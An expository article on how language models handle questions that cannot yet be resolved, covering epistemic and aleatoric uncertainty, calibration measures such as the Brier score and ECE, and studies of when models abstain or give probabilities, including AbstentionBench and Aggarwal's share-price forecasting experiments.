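# How language models should express uncertainty about questions that cannot be resolved yet

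## Questions the model cannot answer and questions nobody can answer yet

A language model is a computer program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Hundreds of millions of people ask such models questions, and a wrong answer often sounds as fluent as a right one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a model's answers show how far to trust them, such as by including a probability or a plain "I don't know". Most of this research uses questions with recorded answers, like those in quizzes and exams, but users also ask about things that nobody has found out and things that have not happened. It is far from obvious that one way of measuring and training uncertainty will work for all these questions.

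### Four questions

Suppose a user asks a model four questions in December 2026. The model's training data contain nothing later than December 2025, its training cutoff.

- What was the birthplace of the deputy mayor of Tartu, Estonia, in 1931?
- Does anything live in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa?
- Who will win the French presidential election of 2027?
- Who won the Hungarian parliamentary election of April 2026?

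The birthplace is a knowledge question because somebody knows the answer or a record contains it, even if the model doesn't know it. An archivist in Tartu could probably find the answer in a parish register or a personnel file in an afternoon.

Nobody yet knows whether Europa's ocean contains life, although the question already has a true answer. A planetary scientist can give better-informed odds than a layperson but can't say for certain. A sample of the water might settle the question, but nobody knows when that will happen.

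The question of who will win the French election is a future question, one about an event that has not happened when the question is asked. Nobody can know the winner yet, because the voters have not voted. The official result will settle the question in the spring of 2027, so its resolution, meaning the moment and the rule that settle a question, is much clearer than that of the Europa question.

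The Hungarian and French elections both fall after the model's cutoff, so its training text contains only polls and speculation about them. A single web search would give the result of the Hungarian election, but the French election hasn't happened yet. A model that treats everything after its cutoff as the future will offer odds on the Hungarian result, which newspapers reported eight months ago.

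The kind of question therefore depends on when somebody asks it. The question of who wins next spring's French election will change kind twice within a day. It will be a future question until the last ballot is cast, an open question while officials count the votes, and a knowledge question once they announce the result.

Scientific problems also get resolved, and with less warning. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the next day independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified it. A model with a December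 2025 cutoff and no search tool will still describe the hypothesis as unsolved, because its information is out of date, as it is about Hungary.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians and engineers have older terms for part of this difference. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, is uncertainty that information available now would reduce. Aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty, from the Latin for a dice game, is uncertainty that no information available now would remove, because the outcome is still open. The uncertainty about the Tartu birthplace and the Hungarian result is epistemic, while much of the uncertainty about the French election is aleatoric.

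A coin flip shows both the appeal of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and the trouble with it. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability of heads before he flips a coin. They happily say 50–50. He then flips it, looks at the result without showing them, and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat 50–50. Their uncertainty has changed from aleatoric to epistemic, because only their ignorance remains after the flip, but their answer is the same. Spiegelhalter doesn't share that uncertainty because he has seen the coin.

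Whether uncertainty is called epistemic therefore depends on who is asking, what they have available, and how much detail they choose to include in their description of the world. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its landing better than chance, so even uncertainty about a coin toss is partly epistemic. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel on earthquake hazard described the same difficulty in practice. An analyst can model future earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a region, or as the product of particular faults whose number, position and stress are uncertain. When little is known about the faults, both models give about the same total uncertainty, but far more of it counts as epistemic in the fault-based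 model. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately epistemic.

Some people do accept that. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends the view, associated with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, that a probability always expresses a rational degree of belief, whether the doubt comes from missing facts or from chance. If this is right, a model can use the same probability scale for Tartu, Europa and France. The view also fits the earthquake panel's own remark that a rational person should make the same bet on a coin before it is flipped as after, while it is still covered.

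The argument does not affect the choice of what to do next. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) makes the distinction depend on the modeller. It defines uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatoric if the modeller sees none. The paper still treats the distinction as useful because it shows where effort could reduce uncertainty. Somebody answering a question can apply it by asking whether anything obtainable today would help. This test works even if a coin's landing could in principle be predicted from its physical state, since nobody can measure that state before the coin is tossed. The test also separates a 50% answer about a future toss from a 50% answer about a coin that has landed under someone's hand, which can be resolved by lifting the hand.

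"Obtainable" needs a precise definition, and a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows why. Young imagines a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every training example comes from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, but the question concerns another place, where the label equals the bit. Any number of further examples from the first place would leave the learner just as uncertain, while a single example from the second would remove all doubt. By the field's standard mathematical measure, this uncertainty is wholly epistemic, because anyone who knew the bit would have none. Yet machine-learning textbooks usually describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that shrinks with more training data, and by that description none of this uncertainty is epistemic. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative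 to a particular way of getting data.

More text from before December 2025 could improve a model's forecast of Hungary's April 2026 election but could not show who won, while one news page from May would. Any practical test of whether a model can answer a question therefore has to specify the model's tools and the date. A model with a search tool should look up the result, and a model without one can only give odds or admit that its information ends too early.

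The question about Europa fits neither definition well. Its answer is already fixed, so the uncertainty is not aleatoric, but existing information could remove hardly any of it. Young calls uncertainty "mechanism-reducible" if only a different source of data can remove it, and that term fits here because a probe might settle the question and no library will. By contrast, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need no new observations, only reasoning that nobody has done yet.

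### Why most future questions contain both kinds

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) offers a better model of an election than a fair coin: an unfamiliar coin that has been flipped only a few times. The next flip is uncertain both because flips are random and because the coin may be biased, whereas a fair coin's odds are already known.

Numbers make the mixture visible. Suppose the coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and both seem equally likely. The probability of heads on the next flip is then 50%, as for a fair coin. The standard way to divide the uncertainty uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals one bit for a 50–50 event. Write $Y$ for the next flip and $J$ for the coin's unknown bias:

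$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}\,[H(Y \mid J)] + I(J;Y)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, one bit. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the 0.88 bits that would remain on average if somebody revealed the coin's bias. The second term is the epistemic part, the 0.12 bits that learning the bias would remove. Studying the coin for a week would therefore help a little but leave most of the uncertainty.

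Uncertainty about an election also divides into what better information could reduce and what nobody can resolve yet, though nobody can calculate the shares as precisely. A good poll would partly reveal how people intend to vote today, but nobody can yet know whether a scandal will break in March. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives a similar example from weapons detection, in which experiments can reduce uncertainty about a detector's false alarm rate, but the time of the next false alarm remains random.

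Information available now can help answer some questions about the future, which complicated even a study designed around pure unpredictability. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested models on questions meant to be unknowable in advance, including whether it would rain on a given day ten days later. The prompts included a rain probability from a weather model. As Aggarwal concedes, ten-day forecasts have modest skill, so a model that read "24%" in the prompt and answered about 24% may have behaved correctly, though the scoring counted it as a failure.

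Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can also make random events depend on one another. A single probability doesn't show this dependence. With a coin known to be fair, the probability of two heads in a row is 25%. With the 30-or-70 coin it is 29%, because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads. Similarly, if a model misjudges how far polls understate one party, its forecasts for twenty constituencies will go wrong together, so those twenty results are much weaker evidence of its general reliability than twenty unrelated ones would be.

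### The same two words in other senses

Machine-learning researchers use these terms to mean at least three different things, so readers who apply these definitions to their papers will be confused.

Aggarwal uses "aleatoric" much as above, for questions whose outcome is still open, where the answer will exist one day but no tool call can fetch it now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use it for ambiguity in the input, such as a question with several valid answers or too little context. The two uses conflict over underspecified questions, which Aggarwal counts as epistemic and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count as aleatoric. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention (declining to give a direct answer) for aleatoric uncertainty, and retrieval or further training for epistemic uncertainty. Abstention may be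 reasonable when a question is ambiguous, but it doesn't suit open outcomes such as whether it will rain tomorrow, because forecasters can give useful probabilities for them.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses "epistemic" and "aleatoric" in a still more distant sense, to classify wrong answers by how confident the model was. An error with stated confidence above 50% is "epistemic", and one at or below 50% is "aleatoric". A second language model sorted the errors by reading the reasoning and ignoring the final number. After Guo and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence better, the "epistemic" share of its errors fell from 92.4% to 34.9%, so most were now "aleatoric". Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. This is an improvement, because the model was confidently wrong less often. But these were factual questions with recorded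 answers, so even the "aleatoric" errors were not about open outcomes.

Researchers also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty mathematically. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, consider a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to its minimum if measured by how many remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments on image classifiers and other systems in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, supposedly separate quantities, rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the problem to researchers using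 only two terms for many different quantities. A claim that a method "separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty" is therefore hard to assess without knowing what its developers meant by those terms.

### Questions that never resolve

Waiting will not resolve some questions. "Was Haydn a greater composer than Schubert?" is a matter of judgement that no future event will settle. "Who won the election?" cannot be answered until the user says which election. "In what year did Norway join the European Union?" has a false premise, because Norway never joined.

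A probability is the wrong kind of reply to any of these questions. The one about composers needs reasons and perhaps a view, the one about Norway needs a correction, and the one about the unnamed election needs a question back to the user. Kirchhof and colleagues emphasize that a chatbot can ask for clarification, while a system that must answer in one shot has to treat an underspecified question as irreducibly uncertain. Studies of factual uncertainty often leave out contested matters. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025), for example, excludes political and philosophical questions. Datasets of "unanswerable" questions, however, often group several of these defects together, sometimes along with future events.

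Future questions can have the same faults. Asked "Will AI change education by 2030?", two people could look at the same schools that year and disagree about the answer. This becomes a proper future question only when somebody writes down what would count as yes and who decides.

### Calibration, the Brier score and ECE

Once questions resolve, evaluators can check a model's calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match the frequency with which its claims turn out true. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of all the claims to which it gives 70% turn out true. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so one claim at 70% that turns out false shows almost nothing about it.

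A verbalized probability is one the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". Software can also compute a probability from the model's token probabilities, the likelihood it assigns internally to each possible next fragment of text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that one can be well calibrated while the other is not, and that users normally see only what the model writes.

A model assigns a probability of 80% to five yes-or-no claims, and four of them turn out true, so that group is perfectly calibrated. It assigns 40% to five other claims, but only one of them (20%) turns out true, so that group is not perfectly calibrated.

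The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. It is computed over groups ("bins") of claims with similar stated probabilities, with each bin weighted by its size. Here the gaps are 0 and 0.20, and each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score works claim by claim. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, and lower is better:

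$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

In the 80% group, each of the four true claims adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the false one adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$, for a sum of 0.80. In the 40% group, the true claim adds $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and each of the four false ones adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$, for a sum of 1.00. Dividing the total of 1.80 by the ten claims gives a Brier score of 0.18.

Two other ways of answering the same ten claims show how the measures differ.

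| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on five claims, 40% on five | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% on five claims, 20% on five | 0 | 0.16 |

Half of the ten claims are true, so a model that answers 50% every time gets a perfect ECE without helping the user tell the true claims from the false ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make this criticism of ECE in general, noting that a model can push it towards zero by always predicting the overall success rate. Such answers lack discrimination, which is the degree to which stated probabilities separate claims that turn out true from those that turn out false. The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination, so the first model, though slightly miscalibrated, scores better than the one that always answers 50%.

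All three calculations require known outcomes. A researcher can look up birthplaces today and will know the result of the French election next spring, but nobody can say when the answer about Europa will be known. The same Brier score also means different things for different kinds of questions, because a forecaster can get a perfect zero on recorded facts but can't expect to score below 0.25 on future tosses of a fair coin.

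## Recognising a question about the future, and declining or giving a probability

A model has to recognise that an outcome is still open before it can respond sensibly to a question about it. Researchers first studied this with collections of questions that nobody can answer. In these collections, the reply counted as correct is usually that nobody knows, even for questions about the future, many of which forecasters would answer with a probability.

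### Datasets that class the future as unknown

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a dataset called SelfAware with 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. For the unanswerable set, they gathered questions from websites such as Quora and kept those that all three annotators judged unanswerable. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 15% were about the future, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?", a type they named "imagination". The rest were scientific questions without a consensus, matters of preference, philosophical puzzles and arithmetic problems with too many unknowns.

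Yin and colleagues marked a model correct on an unanswerable question if part of its reply closely resembled one of 16 stock sentences, including "It is impossible to know" and "It is difficult to predict". They summarised the results with the F1 score, which falls when a model misses unanswerable questions or wrongly flags answerable ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 75%, and two human volunteers averaged 85%.

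*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) treats questions about the future as a separate type. For its dataset, Known-Unknown Questions, crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions without definite answers and explained why each was unknown. The "future unknown" type has 659 questions, such as "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?", and another type has 437 unsolved problems. The scoring does not distinguish between the two, because it reuses the same 16 sentences for every type.

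They also trained several of Meta's Llama 2 models to say that the answers to such questions may be unknown, and why. The F1 score of one chat model with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.55 to 0.79. Its accuracy on ordinary factual questions fell from 33% to 22%, possibly because it began to express doubt about those too.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, wanted models to explain why a question can't be answered as well as say that it can't. Their unknown questions were incomplete, futuristic, incorrect or ambiguous. Given five handwritten examples of each type, a model rewrote thousands of answerable questions as unanswerable ones, wrote replies explaining the problem, and discarded rewrites that were too close to the original. They then trained the model on the rest. Llama 2's F1 score for detecting futuristic questions rose from 0.36 to 0.70 on one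 test set and from 0.22 to 0.95 on another.

Scores like these depend heavily on the test questions. Before any such training, another model, Vicuna, scored 0.33 on the futuristic questions in one of Deng's test sets and 0.90 on those in the other. A detection score from one test set is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises future questions in general.

The stock-sentence method also affects what counts as a good reply. A reply that gave only a forecast, such as "About 2%", would probably fail because it resembles none of the 16 sentences, while one that said only "It is difficult to predict" would pass.

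### Signs of recognition inside a model

Both a model's wording and its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can be evidence of what it can distinguish. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) examined activations in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. They compared two LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, at points where the smaller one was unsure of the next word or word fragment.

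If the large model was nearly certain at such a point, as with "Vänern is the largest lake in", they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic, because a better-informed model can complete the sentence. If the large model was unsure too, as it might be after "Vänern is", they labelled the uncertainty aleatoric. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the small model's activations alone. Given one case of each type, the probe ranked them correctly 93% of the time on Wikipedia articles and, without retraining, 79% of the time on computer code. Guessing would give 50%, and ranking by the small model's own level of uncertainty gave 54%.

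Those figures come from an easier version of the task that left out borderline cases. Including them lowered the probe's accuracy from the high 80s to about 75%. Even so, a small model's activations evidently contain information about whether a more capable model would be certain.

The probe's labels may not show whether an event has happened. "Aleatoric" here means that a text could continue in several ways, and the label also covers facts that the large model hasn't learned. Both models would probably make uncertain predictions about the birthplace of Tartu's deputy mayor and the winner of next year's French election, so the probe would put the two questions in the same class, though only the birthplace is on record.

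### Today's date and the training cutoff

A model cannot reliably tell from wording alone whether a question concerns the future. As the Hungarian election illustrates, it also needs to know today's date, to tell whether the event has happened, and its training cutoff, to tell whether its information could include the result.

A model cannot learn today's date from its training data, because that data was complete before the conversation began. Developers can supply the date in a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. Similarly, each prompt in Aggarwal's experiments opened with the date and described a search tool that could not return information about events that had not yet happened.

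A model may not know its own cutoff, because training text rarely says where the collection ends. Alibaba's Qwen3 gave inconsistent dates when asked for its cutoff. Developers can also state this date. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tried a system prompt that gave December 2023 as the last update and told the model to answer as a highly informed person of that month would. Such an instruction helps only if the date is right. The model may deny knowing things it knows if the date is too early, or present old information as current if it is too late.

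Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether models recognise when their information is out of date. They compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated quiz about current affairs, and expected a model to abstain on questions whose correct answer had changed. When asked for a television series' current audience score, Qwen 2.5 replied that it had no live access, gave September 2023 as its last update and suggested where to look. OLMo 7B, a smaller model, answered "President Hillary Clinton" when asked for the latest sitting president to lose a re-election bid. A web search would have answered both questions, so abstaining is appropriate only when the model has no search tool.

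### The case for declining and the case for a number

When a model correctly recognises that a question is about the future, researchers who study abstention generally want it to say that the answer cannot be known. To a forecaster, that reply leaves out the useful part, which is the probability.

There are good arguments for declining. "Nobody knows yet" is true, but a user given "37%" can't tell whether it came from careful reasoning or from nothing at all. Many questions in the datasets are also too open-ended for a single probability. Nobody has a list of candidates for the fastest transport of 2050, and a model that names one stock out of thousands as the best of the coming decade will almost certainly be wrong. There is also evidence that giving probabilities can do harm. When Aggarwal's models gave probabilities for short-term price movements, those probabilities scored worse than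 a constant 50% would have.

The forecaster can reply that "unknown" is equally true of every future event, so it tells the user nothing about this one. Yin and colleagues included the question "Will nuclear war break out in the world in 2050?" among the worked examples that they showed to models. The approved answer mentions international relations, political tensions and military capabilities, then concludes that the answer is unknown. Somebody who wanted to know whether the risk is closer to one in ten or one in ten thousand would be no wiser. A probability can also be checked against events, whereas a model that always says "unknown" about the future can never be shown to be wrong. (Some scoring rules do give credit for abstaining.)

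People often have to act before the outcome is known, which is the forecaster's best argument. Suppose a user plans to travel to a concert in March, but the singer has fallen ill. A train ticket costs €110 without a refund or €200 with a full refund, and the user will stay at home if the singer cancels. The cheaper ticket costs €110 whatever happens. The refundable one costs €200 only if the concert goes ahead, so if the probability of cancellation is $p$, its expected cost in euros is

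$$200\,(1-p)$$

At a 30% chance of cancellation, the refundable ticket costs €140 on average, so the cheaper one is the better buy. At 60% it costs €80 on average, so the refundable one is better. The two break even at 45%. An answer of "unknown" doesn't help the user choose, and since they must still buy a ticket, they will have to rely on their own guess.

The example also partly addresses the worry about false precision. Forecasts of 20% and 40% lead to the same ticket, so the model's forecast only has to be on the correct side of 45%. But a bad forecast can lose the user as much money as a good one saves. If the true chance is 30% and the model forecasts 60%, the user buys the wrong ticket and loses €30 on average.

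The choice between declining and forecasting therefore depends on whether the model can estimate the chance better than the user can. Knowing that the outcome is still open isn't enough to decide. A model that has read about the singer's illness and past cancellations may well estimate better than a fan. But it probably can't improve on 50% when asked whether a share price will be higher in ten days.

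### What AbstentionBench measured in 2025

AbstentionBench was the broadest test of whether language models decline unanswerable questions when it appeared in 2025. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

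Their best-known result concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models each was built from. Average recall fell from 66% to 46% in one pair and from 71% to 43% in the other. The reported average drop of "24%" matches the mean of those two differences, so it is in percentage points. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. For example, when a question about a sliding ladder left out the ladder's length, the model tried several possible lengths before choosing one of the multiple-choice options.

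The ladder problem differs from a question about next year because the questioner could supply the missing information. Only parts of AbstentionBench concern the future, including the "future unknown" type from Known-Unknown Questions and the small Known Unknowns set, which mixes future events with unsolved problems. FreshQA covers changes that had already happened. AbstentionBench's "answer unknown" group also includes requests that a text-only model cannot carry out, such as translating an audio file.

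Models did comparatively well on questions with unknown answers, and nearly perfectly on Known Unknowns. They did worst on other kinds of questions, such as medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. The 24-point drop is therefore poor evidence that reasoning training made models worse at recognising questions about the future.

The benchmark also leaves unclear whether giving a probability counts as abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include "communicating uncertainty or caveats", so "nobody can know yet, but I'd say 60%" might count, while a plain "60%" might not. Another language model made these judgements and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but its instructions included the label that said whether abstention was the desired response, which could have influenced it. The system prompt with the December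 2023 date told models not to guess when the evidence was insufficient, and to respond "I don't know". This raised abstention, but a model that followed the prompt would give the concertgoer no advice.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Aggarwal also cites the later *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of 263 paired tasks for models that act through software tools. In each pair, the model should act in one task and hold back in the other. The best of 17 models reached 59.5% accuracy on the pairs, and skill at ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of success. Those tasks don't ask for forecasts either. Aggarwal's own experiments provide the most detailed evidence on how newer models handle questions about the future.

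### Market data and the willingness to answer

In August 2026 Aggarwal reported testing 12 models on 40 questions about whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. He chose cases in which rises and falls were equally common, all from after the models' training cutoffs. The prompt cast the model as an analyst's assistant and offered three options: give its "best directional probabilistic call", search the web, or tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted telling the client this as correct and making any directional call as a failure, which he called commitment.

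He then varied the data that accompanied each question. The fullest version was a panel of technical indicators, which are statistics that traders compute from past prices and trading volumes. In a second experiment, with 24 other price questions, he replaced some or all of the panel's numbers with values for the same asset from a different date. The false panels were internally consistent, so a model could not detect the substitution.

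| Experiment | Data shown with the question | Share of replies that gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 share-price questions | None | 6.5% |
| | Two prices | 14.8% |
| | Full panel | 54.0% |
| | Full panel for a different company | 3.5% |
| 24 other price questions | Prices and two indicators | 24.5% |
| | Full panel, real | 37.6% |
| | Full panel, six indicators false | 38.3% |
| | Full panel, every number false | 36.8% |

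False data had about the same effect as real data. Aggarwal concludes that the panel's professional look prompts models to answer, whatever information it contains. The result fits that conclusion, but it is less surprising if short-term prices are nearly unpredictable. The real panel would then have been nearly useless for prediction too, and the models could not have known which panel was false. The experiment shows that useless data can make models more willing to answer, but not how they would treat data that help. Aggarwal sometimes describes the 24.5% baseline as having no panel, but those prompts did contain a short one, so the second experiment starts from a higher level than the first.

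The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the second experiment, three Anthropic models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4.2% of questions with the short panel, 62.5% with the full real panel and 70.8% when six indicators were false. Four models never answered, although one mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read. Three others nearly always answered.

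Individual models were also inconsistent across experiments. Aggarwal ran a third experiment with questions about cryptocurrency prices, sports fixtures and rain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered 45.8% of the questions with the real panel in the second experiment but answered none with the fullest data in the third. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 12.5% to 86.1% between the same two conditions. These results can't support a ranking of models by caution.

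The third experiment included control questions whose answers were on the panel, such as whether a displayed indicator was above 42.6. The models never declined one of these in 864 attempts, and 99.9% of their answers were correct, so they could evidently read the panels and were not declining everything. But Aggarwal did not deliberately include questions of difficulty between reading a number off a screen, which is trivial, and predicting a share price, which is nearly impossible. An example would be an election with good polls, where a forecaster could make a useful prediction.

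Another test suggests the models could recognise an unpredictable question when prompted to check. Aggarwal told them to classify each question as knowable or not before choosing what to do. With the full panel, they called 90% of the questions irreducibly uncertain, and the share they answered fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent lowered that share only to 47.6%. The classification may have worked partly by suggestion, since a model that had just called an outcome unpredictable could then choose an option that used the same word.

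### What counts as a failure

Aggarwal's headline figure of 54.0% depends on a scoring choice that a forecaster would dispute. Models that chose to answer had to give a probability, but any probability, even 50%, counted as a failure. When an event is as likely to happen as not, 50% is the best possible forecast and means much the same as "this is unpredictable".

Aggarwal also reports that the figure for the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5% if only answers at least 15 points away from 50% count, so most of the commitments were mild. Data made the models much more willing to give a probability, but the average distance of those probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 points with no data to 7.7 points with the full panel.

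The models' answers were mild but still misleading. Their Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always answering 50%. If every answer had leaned 7.7 points in a random direction, the score would have been about $0.25 + 0.077^2 = 0.256$, so most of the excess over 0.250 came from leaning the wrong way. Events to which the models gave 55–65% happened only 35% of the time, while events given 35–45% happened 67% of the time. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the models gave the higher probability to the one that didn't 65% of the time, which is worse than chance.

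This is the study's best evidence for declining to answer, but the sample is small. The 257 scored answers cover only 40 price movements, and the models agreed with one another about 90% of the time. They tended to expect recent trends to continue, and in this sample prices more often reversed. Over a different few months, the same habit might have looked harmless or even skilful.

It is doubtful that declining was correct for the sport and weather questions. A stronger team beats a weaker one more often than not, and a model that repeated the rain forecast in the weather panel may have been right to do so. Aggarwal did not collect the results of those events, so the accuracy of the forecasts is unknown. Yet weather shows the largest effect in the third experiment, where the share of weather questions answered rose from 9.1% without data to 55.7% with the full panel. Aggarwal calls weather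 the weakest of his four subjects and relies mainly on the cryptocurrency questions, whose outcomes he checked.

### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal next tried to train a model with only 3 billion parameters to decline unpredictable questions. He wrote 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases included a panel of impressive but useless data, and each of these had a matching case in which the panel did settle the question. Declining whenever a panel appeared would have failed on the matching cases, so the model had to learn to judge whether the data answered the question.

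The trained model answered none of the 40 share-price questions, whatever data accompanied them, but it answered all the matched questions that could be answered from the data. With so few cases, the true rate of answering share-price questions could be as high as about 9%. When the model saw two prices, it chose to search the web on 27 of the 40 questions, which was the wrong way to decline because no search could find a price that didn't exist yet.

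All of the unpredictable questions in the third experiment contained the word "will" and none of the control questions did, so a model could have got a perfect score by declining every question in the future tense. To rule this out, Aggarwal built a set of 240 further questions. Some concerned the future but had a definite answer, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Others concerned the present but had a hidden answer, such as what number a covered die shows. The model declined none of the 48 answerable future questions and all of the 54 unanswerable present ones, the reverse of what a rule based on tense would produce. It may still have picked up some of the answers from words such as "fair" and "covered".

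The trained behaviour also depended on the format of the prompt. When the prompt left no room for reasoning, the model often called the search tool instead of declining, and its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. Aggarwal also trained models on a slightly smaller set of 516 cases. In one of those runs, with no room to reason, the model answered all 48 of the cryptocurrency and weather questions it should have declined. Its probabilities were on average 18.5 percentage points away from 50%, further than those of the large models it was meant to improve on.

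Training also damaged the model's probabilities. The example answers used only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no. In the format without reasoning, the model stated an average confidence of 84.0% on answerable questions but was right 57.2% of the time. Aggarwal concludes that fixed targets like these destroy a model's ability to express graded uncertainty.

A forecaster would object to the whole approach because it rewards declining to answer even when the probability is known. One question in the test with hidden answers asks whether a fair die, already rolled and covered, came up at least 6. The probability is exactly one in six, but the trained model received full marks for declining to answer such questions.

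## Getting a probability out of a model

There are four main ways to get a probability out of a language model: read the probabilities it computes for each word, ask it to write a number, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or train a small classifier on its activations. Researchers developed most of these methods on knowledge questions, where the useful number is the chance that the model's answer is right. For a question about the future, people usually want the chance that the event will happen, and some of the methods don't measure that.

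### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Suppose a user asks whether a singer will cancel a March concert. A model could give its confidence in an answer ("No, and I'm 70% sure") or the probability of the event ("There is a 30% chance of cancellation"). Both replies express the same forecast, and subtracting either number from 100% gives the other.

Converting a yes-or-no answer and its stated confidence into a probability fails when the confidence isn't the chance of being right. Taken literally, "Yes, 30% sure" means that "no" is more likely, so the model should have answered "no". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting on prediction-market questions, warns that low confidence in a "yes" signals indecision rather than a belief in "no".

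A model can also have confidence in a probability. In one prompt from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), the model has to give the probability of an event and then its confidence in that probability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second number could be useful, since a forecaster could give 50% with high confidence for a coin known to be fair and with low confidence for an unfamiliar coin. But a single toss can't show whether the second number was right, because the result doesn't make "50%" true or false.

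| Method | What the number refers to on a knowledge question | What it refers to on a future question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The chance that the model writes this answer | The chance that the model writes this prediction |
| A number in words | The chance that the answer is right | The chance of the event, if the prompt asks for it |
| Agreement among samples | The share of runs that give this answer | The share of runs that predict the event |
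| A probe trained on correctness | The chance that the answer is right | The chance that the model's prediction is right |

### Reading token probabilities

A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) according to the probabilities it has computed. If the $n$ tokens of an answer had probabilities $q_1$ to $q_n$, multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

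If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Long answers get low products because they are long, so researchers often take the $n$-th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.71 here. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses the plain average, which would be 0.73. The choice of formula can therefore double a model's apparent confidence in the same answer.

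All three figures describe a piece of text. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) separates the probability of a string from the probability that a statement is true, and the two can differ a lot. For example, a model may split its probability between "Holland" and "the Netherlands", so each name gets a lower probability than the model gives to the country itself.

The gap matters more for forecasts. A model asked for a probability might write "90%" with probability 0.4, "80%" with probability 0.4 and "70%" with probability 0.2. The first 0.4 is the chance that the model writes "90%" and doesn't directly measure how likely the event is. To get a single forecast, one could average the percentages, weighting each by the probability that the model writes it, which gives 82%.

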